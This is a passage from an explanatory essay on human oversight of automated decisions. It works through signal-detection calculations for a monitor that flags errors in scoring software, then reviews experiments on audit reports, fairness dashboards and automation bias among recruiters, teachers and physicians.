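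### When errors are rare

Now suppose engineers improve the system until only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. The monitor still catches 80 per cent of errors and flags 5 per cent of sound outputs. Per 1,000 outputs, it flags an average of 1.6 wrong ones and about 50 sound ones, so about 3 per cent of its flags are right. The overseer used to open four flagged files for every real error and now opens 32. The monitor's sensitivity hasn't changed, but she could easily conclude that it has stopped working.

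The monitor would need to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the old rate, to make a quarter of its flags right again without missing more errors. Raising its threshold would not be enough, because with a d' of 2.5, raising it far enough to reach that share would leave the monitor finding only 36 per cent of the errors.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that well below 1 per cent of cases in real baggage checks and cancer screening contain a target.

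The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read only those 100 images, so half of what they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during the ordinary screening work.

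A monitor divides the overseer's workload into flagged outputs, where errors are more common, and unflagged outputs, where they are rarer. In the original example, 2 per cent of all outputs were wrong, compared with 25 per cent of flagged outputs and 0.4 per cent of the rest. If overseers respond to rarity as the radiologists did, they will look harder at the flagged outputs and miss more of the four errors in the others, even if they intend to read everything.

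### What silence tells the overseer

The absence of a flag is evidence that an output is sound. Sound outputs are 4.75 times as likely as wrong ones to go unflagged (0.95/0.20), so the absence of a flag divides the odds of an error by 4.75. A flag multiplies those odds by 16, because wrong outputs are 16 times as likely as sound ones to be flagged (0.80/0.05). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) explains that a rational user should therefore need less further evidence to conclude that an output is wrong after an alarm, and more when there is none.

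The table below extends the invented example to overseers who read all the files and adjust their thresholds by the right amount. It assumes that, without help, each overseer overrules 5 per cent of sound outputs, has a threshold that suits how serious she thinks each kind of mistake is, and makes mistakes unrelated to the monitor's. In the middle column, she recognises the same share of errors as she did alone.

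| | Without the monitor | Reads only flagged files | Reads all files and adjusts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak overseer: errors found | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Weak overseer: sound outputs overruled | 49 | 2 | 30 |
| Strong overseer: errors found | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| Strong overseer: sound outputs overruled | 49 | 2 | 26 |

Both overseers improve on both measures if they read everything and adjust perfectly. Even then, the weak overseer's result comes mostly from deferring to the monitor. She overrules about half of the sound outputs the monitor flags, and on average finds less than one of the four errors it misses.

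Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the best that a person and a warning device can achieve together in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. If each has a sensitivity (d') of 1, their combined d' is at most about 1.3. If the device has a d' of 2 and the person has a d' of 1, the person raises the total to 2.06 at most. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. People may do worse than they would alone if they trust a poor device too much, and worse than the device alone if they trust an excellent one too little.

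Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people moved their thresholds less than the theory recommends. In one, participants listened for a sound while a light indicated when it was likely. They mostly gave the light too little weight, but when it was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound was still the better source of information. An overseer with a very good monitor could make the same mistake and stop looking for errors when the monitor gives no warning.

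### Missing the same errors

The calculations above assume that the monitor and the overseer make unrelated mistakes. If the monitor catches only errors that the overseer would have caught anyway, it adds nothing except speed. For example, if the 16 errors it flags are all among the 18 that the strong overseer would find alone, together they still find only 18 of the 20. If the monitor's 16 include the two she would miss, they can find all 20. The monitor has the same d' in both cases, so a vendor's figures for the monitor alone are not enough to predict how much it would help a particular overseer.

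The weak overseer benefits even in the worst case. If the 16 errors the monitor flags include all 10 that she would find alone, it still flags six that she would miss.

Unica and her monitor probably miss different errors. She cannot see that an almost identical applicant would have received a much better score, and the monitor cannot detect that a degree comes from a notorious university. Under the theory, the monitor should therefore help her, but only if she keeps reading files it has not flagged. A monitor built from the same data and assumptions as the scoring software would be less useful, because it could miss the same errors as the software's designers.

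### How readily the monitor should warn

The right threshold depends on how common errors are and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula that Meyer and Kuchar use becomes:

β* = (share of sound outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Here β* is the likelihood ratio at which the monitor should start to warn. If β* is 3, for example, the monitor should flag an output only when the evidence is at least three times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. The corresponding value of c is ln β* / d'.

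In the invented example, 980 sound outputs and 20 wrong ones give a ratio of 49. The monitor's c of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 2.7, which is the right threshold if a miss is 49/2.7, or about 18, times as bad as a false alarm. If Unica spends ten minutes reading each false alarm, this threshold is right only if missing an error is as bad as losing three hours of work, and missing one that deprives someone of a PhD place is far worse.

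If the university decided that a miss was 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would produce about 263 flags instead of 65, including 19 of the 20 errors. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives a similar reason for frequent warnings in pharmacies, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss may cause a dispensing error.

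The formula leaves out a drawback of a low threshold. With 263 flags, the monitor finds more errors, but Unica may read each file less carefully and recognise fewer of them. The monitor's false alarms do less harm than hers, however. If it flags a sound score, she loses ten minutes, but if she then overrules that score, an applicant may suffer. The monitor should therefore warn on less evidence than Unica needs to change a decision.

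The threshold also has to change when errors become rarer. If 2 in 1,000 outputs are wrong and a miss is still 18 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would flag about six outputs per 1,000 and catch slightly less than half of the errors. A vendor who sets the threshold on test data in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore deliver a monitor that warns far too often in normal use.

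### When there is no agreed right answer

All these calculations require someone to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, use a hiring example from Langer and colleagues to show why it is often impossible to know which outputs were unfair. A software provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software then selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. But the employer may consider it fair, and a court might use a different test. With such small numbers, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

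A different standard of fairness can turn false alarms into hits without any change in the monitor. Suppose a second expert reviews the 1,000 outputs in the invented example and considers 20 more of them unfair. The monitor's d' rises from 2.5 to about 3.2 if it had flagged all 20, but falls to about 1.4 if it had flagged none. People who disagree about which outputs are unfair will therefore also disagree about how well the monitor detects them.

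One reply is that an organisation can agree to ask only whether the system kept to its fairness contract. A counterexample then proves a breach, even if people disagree about fairness in general. If the system is simple enough to run on every possible input, the organisation could also count the breaches that the monitor missed and calculate a proper hit rate, though only for breaches of the contract. The count would not show whether Alexa's score was too low or her counterpart's was too high.

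Later outcomes can help answer that question. If students with low scores do as well as those with high scores, the software has probably underrated them. But the university observes only the people it admitted, so if it wrongly rejected Alexa, it could not learn how she would have done there. Outcomes can also reflect unfair treatment. Data about people often contain biases, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. If supervisors neglected students from certain universities, for example, those students' poor results would seem to confirm the software's low scores.

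The university could also plant cases, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. It could take old applications, change a detail that everyone agrees should not matter, and mix the ones whose scores changed a lot in with the new applications. It would then know the right answer for these cases and could measure both the monitor and Unica against it. The results would cover only the kinds of unfairness that someone had thought to plant.

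## Experiments with reports on how a system performs

Planted cases would show the university how often its scoring software treats applicants unfairly, and someone would have to report that figure to the managers who decide whether to keep the software. Unlike Unica, who considers a particular applicant, these managers would work from a few numbers, perhaps a chart, and whatever else the report includes. Several experiments have examined whether people in this position understand such reports and make better decisions with them.

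### What reports leave out

Suppose the vendor tells the university that its software scored 97 per cent of test applicants consistently. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose six kinds of context that a report should give alongside a result like this. For the university, they come down to these questions:

- Who ran the test, and what do they know about the subject?
- Which version of the software did they test, for which use, and when will the result be out of date?
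- How did they test it, and what counted as consistent?
- How much access, time and money did they have?
- Who chose them and who paid them?
- Did anyone independent check their work, and where can readers report mistakes?

Staufer and colleagues then looked for this information in 20 reports on leading AI models that developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and early 2025. All 20 explained at least in outline what the testers had examined and how. Only seven gave any details of the testers' access and resources. Three covered the choice of testers or conflicts of interest, but those mostly discussed people who had done the test tasks to provide a human score for comparison. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Official guidance may partly explain these gaps, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies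 called for details of access and resources.

These figures measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report that disclosed that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for review. But without this information, a reader can't tell whether the 97 per cent came from two days' work by the vendor's engineers or six weeks' work by outsiders.

Auditors also have few tools for explaining their results. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for AI audits and found only two for communicating an audit's findings, both of which display datasets. Most of the others help auditors set standards or measure performance. The researchers also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, and many of their complaints were about problems with the evidence itself, which a clearer report would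 not solve. Several doubted that popular methods of analysis were valid. Outside auditors struggled to get data, and one said that companies mostly let in people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A government auditor pointed out that changing a system's inputs can produce combinations unlike any real user, which is also a weakness of Unica's monitor.

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who thought that auditors currently use the reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time and often lack the technical knowledge, so they read the reports only for the main points. They may therefore take in the least detail about a system, although they have the most power to stop it.

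### Finding the worst-treated group

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people without technical training can use a detailed report on fairness. Their dashboard, FairAware, describes a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in common biases involving age, gender and language. For each group of candidates, the dashboard shows four metrics:

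- Group balance compares the group's chance of getting a suggestion with the average chance.
- The impact ratio divides the group's chance by that of the best-treated group.
- Consistency measures how often similar candidates get the same result.
- What-if fairness measures how often the result would change if, for example, a woman were a man.

An overall score combines the four, and users can change how much each one counts.

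The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a tutorial, they spent an average of about 17 minutes on tasks with the dashboard. One task was to pick a characteristic, such as age, and name the group that the program disadvantaged most. Of the 70, 42 (60 per cent) answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers.

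Participants also took the same nine-question test before and after the tasks. The median score was 39.6 per cent before and 43.2 per cent after. Most of the marks depended on understanding the overall score, so the test only partly measured how well people understood the four metrics. Neither score predicted who would find the right group. This may be because the dashboard's home page displays the three groups with the worst scores, so people can point to one of them without knowing what the numbers mean. A manager with this level of understanding could tell engineers where to look, but might struggle to judge whether the gap was serious enough to withdraw the software.

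It isn't clear how much the dashboard helped, because every participant used it and there was no group without it for comparison. A participant who chose gender could have answered "women" from general knowledge, especially since the researchers had built in common biases. Jakob and colleagues found that people suspect discrimination more readily when it fits their expectations, so a harder test would include an unexpected bias, such as one against the most experienced candidates. The small gain in test scores may also have come partly from answering the same questions twice.

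Participants who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to find the right group (p = 0.011). Verheyden and colleagues conclude that finding bias takes time, and sensibly recommend treating the result of a single session as preliminary. However, participants worked at their own pace, so the result may reflect careful people both taking longer and making fewer mistakes. In that case, giving a careless manager more time would achieve little.

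An organisation could not simply pick the people who feel most confident, because participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). Even specialists can mix up the metrics. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio so that values below 0.8 are a warning sign, yet in their discussion they write that a high ratio indicates unfairness. They suggest adding short questions to the dashboard, such as whether the overall score would go up or down if a group's balance got worse, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

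### Preferring a report and choosing well

A shorter report might suit a manager with little time. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that summarises an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, risks and benefits, and compared it with a longer report on the same points. Their 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant read the card for one of two imaginary supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, the participant wrote an email for or against using the system.

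Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used. Emails written with the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for the report. All three groups also finished faster with the card, by an average of 1 to 2.5 minutes. The card was the favourite of 58 per cent of the developers, 58 per cent of the compliance experts and 70 per cent of the public.

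However, no decision in this study could be wrong, since participants were free to support or oppose either system. An email got a high rating if it made a clear recommendation and backed it with arguments about risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce the risks. The card has a section for each of these topics, so a writer could do well by working through it. An email could get a 5 and still recommend a system that the supermarket ought to reject. The ratings are good evidence that people find and use information more easily on the card. This is an advantage, because a manager cannot weigh a risk that she missed in a long report, but it doesn't show that she would choose better. Some participants also worried that the card was too simple, and Bogucka and colleagues do not want it to replace full reports where an organisation has to prove that it complies with the rules.

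In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real decision by asking people to choose between two AI models. Developers usually publish a description, called a model card, with each model. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 of these cards and found that only 14 per cent mentioned risks, and 96 per cent of those repeated text from other cards. Their program, RiskRAG, drafts a fuller risk report from the cards of similar models and records of past incidents. The report lists risks that probably apply to the model rather than findings from a test of it, so it isn't strictly an audit result.

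In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each made two choices, one between two models that describe photographs and one between two models that turn speech into subtitles. They first chose based on short descriptions. Then they read about a real incident and looked at the risks of both models, in ordinary model cards for one choice and in RiskRAG reports for the other. They could then change their minds.

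Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations for their final choices, partly by counting the risks and countermeasures they mentioned. Developers and designers gave better explanations with RiskRAG, while the improvement among media professionals was small enough to be due to chance. Among developers, 82 per cent changed their minds after reading the RiskRAG reports, compared with 76 per cent after reading the ordinary cards. For designers, the figures were 70 and 62 per cent.

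It is hard to say whether these changes of mind were a good thing, because the researchers deliberately paired models with similar strengths and risks, so that neither was the right choice. People also became less confident after reading about the risks, more so with RiskRAG, and the researchers took this as a sign of more careful thought. But the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant, and a long list of risks can also make people less confident by confusing them. A pair in which one model was clearly better would have made a stronger test. For example, the researchers could have paired a speech model that often invented words during pauses with one that rarely did, and counted how many people chose the better one for subtitles.

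### Telling people that a system is biased

An earlier experiment measured the decisions themselves. For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), 350 online volunteers judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. They judged ten applicants, each shown with an AI model's prediction, then read the results of a test of the model and judged ten more. According to the test, the model had predicted timely repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The women's rate was about two-thirds of the men's, well below the 80 per cent threshold used in US discrimination law.

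Some participants saw each applicant's gender in the files. The others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down people from women's colleges. The university was a proxy, a fact that lets a model discriminate by gender without data on gender. Some of these participants also learned which colleges had mostly female students, while the rest read only a general explanation of proxies. With every file, some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

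Goyal and colleagues counted it as an approval when a participant judged that someone would repay on time, and compared how often each participant approved women and men. The table gives the results for participants who saw each person's university but not their gender.

| Change | Saw the model as unfair | Gap between men's and women's approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart, before any disclosure | No clear change | Wider |
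| Disclosing the model's bias, without the chart | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias and the link to women's colleges, without the chart | More often | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias, with the chart | More often | Narrower |
| Disclosing the bias and the link, with the chart | More often | Narrower |
| Adding the chart and the disclosures, compared with having neither | More often | No clear change |

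When the files showed gender directly, the disclosure again had no clear effect without the chart. With the chart, participants approved more women afterwards, but the gap between women and men did not shrink significantly.

People could thus realise that the model was unfair and still make decisions that were just as unequal. One likely reason is that a figure for a whole group doesn't identify the individuals whom the model has misjudged. In each set of ten applicants, the model had approved two of the five women and three of the five men. Approving one more woman would have made the rates equal, but the disclosure didn't indicate which of the three rejected women to approve. The chart gave participants a clue, because it showed when a rejection depended heavily on the college. It also mattered whether they knew which colleges were for women. One participant, who had read about the bias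 but not about its link to particular colleges, suspected that an applicant had attended a women's college but did not know how to tell whether the model had discriminated.

The last row of the table shows that giving people more information can make their decisions worse. On its own, the chart led participants to accept more of the model's biased predictions, perhaps because it made the predictions look well founded. The disclosures seem to have done little more than offset this effect. Some participants still trusted the model after reading about its bias, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

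Every participant read about the bias halfway through, so part of the change between the two sets of applicants may have come from practice, or from guessing that the study was about fairness. A group that read something neutral instead would have helped to separate these effects. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point when participants had the chart and both disclosures. This doesn't clearly show worse judgement, because the researchers had added genders to real loan records so that women repaid on time less often than men, and approving both equally often would tend to lower accuracy. Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable depends on what the lender means by fair.

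### How often a system fails, and where

The simplest report gives only an error rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the effect of this figure on 175 students, who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue using an easy rule. For about half the students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others it was the reverse. An AI system gave advice on 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about all ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. Before they started, one group read that 20 per cent of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

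The researchers analysed the students' answers to the pictures with 40 per cent dark cells in three blocks of five, two with the AI's advice and one after they had switched it off. In the second block, students who had read "20 per cent wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed students. No other difference between groups in any block was significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the two wordings did not produce significantly different results in this experiment. The groups also did about equally well once the AI was switched off, so there is little evidence here that the error rate protected students against picking up the system's bias.

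The uninformed students estimated that the system was wrong 22 per cent of the time, closer to the true 17 per cent than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet they made the most errors on the pictures where its advice was wrong. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had likewise underestimated their aid and followed it anyway. Not knowing how often a system fails therefore does not seem to be the main problem.

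A short calculation shows how little an error rate can do by itself. A student who always follows the AI gets 50 of the 60 pictures right, or 83 per cent. Suppose that she takes the warning to heart and rejects a fifth of the recommendations at random. On average, her share of correct answers will be

(0.8 × 50/60) + (0.2 × 10/60) = 0.70,

or 70 per cent, because most of the advice she rejects is sound. If she knew instead that the system failed on pictures with 40 per cent dark cells, she could reject those ten recommendations and get everything right. In terms of signal detection theory, an error rate by itself can only make people more suspicious, while a description of the errors can make them better at recognising one. The warning presumably helped some of the real students because it made them look at the pictures more carefully, and in this task they could see the answer for themselves.

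Vicente and Matute ran two more experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, in which they warned some participants that AI can be wrong or biased but gave no figure. In the first, participants who read the warning picked up less of the system's bias. The second also included a group that worked without AI advice. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI advice still made more errors than people without it, so removing the system would have been better than warning people about it. An overseer who handles single cases usually cannot remove the system, but a manager who decides whether to use it can. The result depends on the task, since people could do this one well without help.

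Earlier research on general warnings is mixed. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with wrong answers from AI. In one, reading the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to the sources of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to be misled by particular false statements.

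In an experiment, Cabrera and colleagues told people in which kinds of cases an AI system tended to fail. These descriptions helped people check for errors and judge when to rely on the system in three types of task. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for such targeted information promising but limited. Vicente and Matute's tissue task would suit a direct comparison, because another group could read that the system often fails when slightly fewer than half of the cells are dark.

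Most of the experiments in the review recorded only whether people ultimately relied on the AI. When a warning has no effect in such a study, the results don't show whether people ignored it, became suspicious but did not check, or checked and missed the error. An organisation would want to know which, because ignored warnings might call for a better notice and missed errors for better training. Goyal and colleagues could distinguish recognising unfairness from correcting it because they asked people about the unfairness and also measured whether they corrected it.

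Describing the errors has drawbacks too. Someone has to find the pattern first, and many systems fail in ways that are much harder to describe than a proportion of dark cells. The description goes out of date when the vendor changes the software, and it could draw attention away from everything else, as the automated reviews did in the study by Tufano and colleagues. If the university told Unica that the software was unreliable for applicants from low-ranked universities, she might stop looking for unfair scores among the rest.

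### Volunteers and managers

Apart from the students in the tissue experiment, the participants in the main experiments described here were mostly paid volunteers from Prolific. They usually spent minutes on each task, and nobody got or lost a loan, a job or a diagnosis because of the participants' decisions. Bogucka and colleagues recruited compliance experts, and Verheyden and colleagues recruited HR employees, but these participants judged systems that their employers did not use.

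Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A manager who is responsible for a decision may read the report more carefully than a volunteer would. But she may also have already spent most of her budget on the software and have good reasons not to dwell on bad news. She also does not have to decide immediately, and can ask the auditor what a figure means, order another test or approve the software for part of its intended use. If a report helps mainly by leading people to ask such questions, an experiment that only lets them answer yes or no, or pick one of two models, will not measure that benefit.

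The experiments also gave people broadly reliable information. Vicente and Matute rounded the error rate from 17 to 20 per cent, and RiskRAG's reports may have contained some risks that did not apply, but nobody set out to mislead the participants about how well a system worked. A vendor might mislead readers by choosing the most flattering test or leaving out who had paid for it. Staufer and colleagues expect their six kinds of context to help readers in this situation, but they based the proposal on earlier papers and interviews and did not test it on decision-makers. An inexpensive experiment could do so using the university's 97 per cent figure. Half of the participants would read that the vendor's engineers had run the test in two days, and the other half that independent auditors had spent six weeks on it. If both groups approved the software equally often, printing the context in a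 report would not be enough.

Studying real managers would be much harder, because an organisation may decide only a few times a year whether to adopt a system, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Advice on single cases is easier to study because one person may make dozens of decisions in an hour and the researchers can know the right answer to each.

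## Experiments with AI advice on single cases

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to a flight experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Students missed about 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent without the aid. They also followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

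The 65 per cent figure has no comparison group, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow. It also combines different kinds of mistake. Some students may never have looked at the gauges, while others may have looked but trusted the aid over the gauges, or not taken in what they saw. A reminder to check would help only the students who had not looked.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies in the same simulator. Some students worked with a co-pilot who also watched for events while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some learned in training that they must check each one. None of these measures had a clear effect. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced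 events. One possible reason is that people can check an instruction when it appears but have no cue to look for an unannounced event.

Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. When an organisation asks its overseers how they check a system, they may therefore describe rules they believe in but do not follow.

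### Recruiters who knew that the AI could discriminate

The students and pilots could have found the right answer on their instruments, but recruiters have no such instruments. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission therefore had to create a situation in which they knew how well each applicant would do. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people received play money as a loan and decided how much to pay back.

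The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" model used each person's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with help from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that applicant had repaid.

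Professionals who used the generic AI read a warning that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They could also see how it arrived at each grade. In one example, a man got two pluses for his gender and a woman got two minuses. The professionals could have disregarded the line about gender, but they followed the generic AI as often as other professionals followed the fair one.

The AI influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and professionals who used it did too. The fair AI did not remove their preference for Germans.

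However, they did not follow either AI very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Such weak influence also makes it hard to detect whether people follow one system slightly less than the other. Still, it was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. In a company that handles thousands of applications, each recruiter could feel that she was deciding for herself while the AI consistently put women at a disadvantage.

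The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the generic AI's advice. It predicted performance in the hiring task with 91 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for the fair version, and most of them would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. The warning that the AI might discriminate had not included what their employer wanted them to do about it, and participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

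### Harsh and lenient marks

People can agree more easily on how many of five answers are right than on which job applicant is better. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a marking task of this kind. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list stating which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

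The table shows the average difference between these marks and the correct mark. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be 3 points off, and one who counted the correct answers would be 0 points off.

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The label made a statistically significant difference for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22 per cent after adjusting for differences between the teachers, while the unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14 per cent. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

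The label mattered less than the large errors teachers made under either label. Their marks were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they had the list of correct answers. They may have stayed close to the suggested 5, or they may have had their own reasons for a different mark. Some commented that they consider illness or a difficult family situation when they grade. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the 5 influenced them.

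Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in the AI, but the evidence for this is rather confusing. Their analysis attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the decision may have influenced the rating instead of the other way round. The finding that younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers deferred most to the AI is also uncertain, because the differences between some of these groups were within the margin of error.

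Unica's decision about Alexa involves a harsh machine error. The table gives some reason for optimism, since teachers came closer to the right mark when the suggestion was too harsh than when it was too lenient. This fits Jakob and colleagues' finding that people suspect unfairness more readily when a decision harms someone. But Unica might have corrected the same low score a little more if it had come from a colleague.

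### An AI aid that stopped working

The teachers judged only one exercise each, so they could not learn from experience how reliable the AI was. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified a series of heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers reduced in steps from 90 per cent to 60, then 50 and finally 0. Neely (2026) gives the main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 agreed that it had when the researchers asked them directly.

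The physicians were not simply obeying the AI. It was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who always followed it would have scored zero. The results would fit a physician who followed the AI in about 26 per cent of cases throughout and was right in 78 per cent of the others:

first block: (0.26 × 0.90) + (0.74 × 0.78) = 0.81

last block: (0.26 × 0) + (0.74 × 0.78) = 0.58

This model is rough because it assumes that all the sounds were equally difficult, but in the last block the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. It still illustrates how modest reliance on the AI can do a lot of damage if it stays the same while the AI gets worse.

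The failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice, which should have made it easier to notice. But the task tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training. The study suggests that organisations look for patterns across thousands of decisions, which no individual physician can see. Neely recommends planting known errors among the cases, as the university could do with altered applications. Both proposals would produce audit results that cover the software and the people using it together.

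### Deciding before seeing the advice

The heart-sound study also tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Doing so did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

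An influential earlier experiment had more encouraging results. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 online participants to choose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the advice and an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

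Several differences between the two studies could explain the results. Deciding first protects people only if they have a good chance of being right and can remember their reasons. Most people know something about food and can look at the meal again, while a physician who is unsure about a heart sound has little to support her first impression.

The physicians' AI also deteriorated after a good start, unlike the AI in the meal experiment. Someone who writes down her own answer first will notice that the AI agrees with her in most of the early cases, and she might then take a later disagreement as evidence that she is wrong.

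The comparison groups differed as well. Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with advice that came with explanations. If explanations make people more trusting, there was more over-reliance for cognitive forcing to reduce. The medical study was also small. If its two groups were about equal in size, each had about 24 physicians, and a gap of 13 percentage points in one block could be partly due to chance. We can reasonably conclude that deciding first did not protect these physicians when the AI failed, but not that it generally makes people's decisions worse.

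### Explaining the advice

Many AI systems highlight the facts or words that most influenced an output, so that people have a reason to accept or reject each piece of advice and don't have to rely on a first impression. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether such highlighting makes decisions more accurate or fairer. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They saw suggestions from an AI whose errors followed gender stereotypes, so it tended to mistake female professors for teachers.

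One group saw highlighted words associated with gender, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third saw no highlighting. Everyone saw the same suggestions.

Both kinds of highlighting changed which suggestions participants rejected, but neither made them more accurate or better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones. Participants who saw the gendered words highlighted overruled more of the stereotypical suggestions, whether or not these were correct, and the error rates for men and women became more equal. Participants who saw the job-related words highlighted did the opposite, classifying more men as professors, even men who were teachers, and the error rates became less equal.

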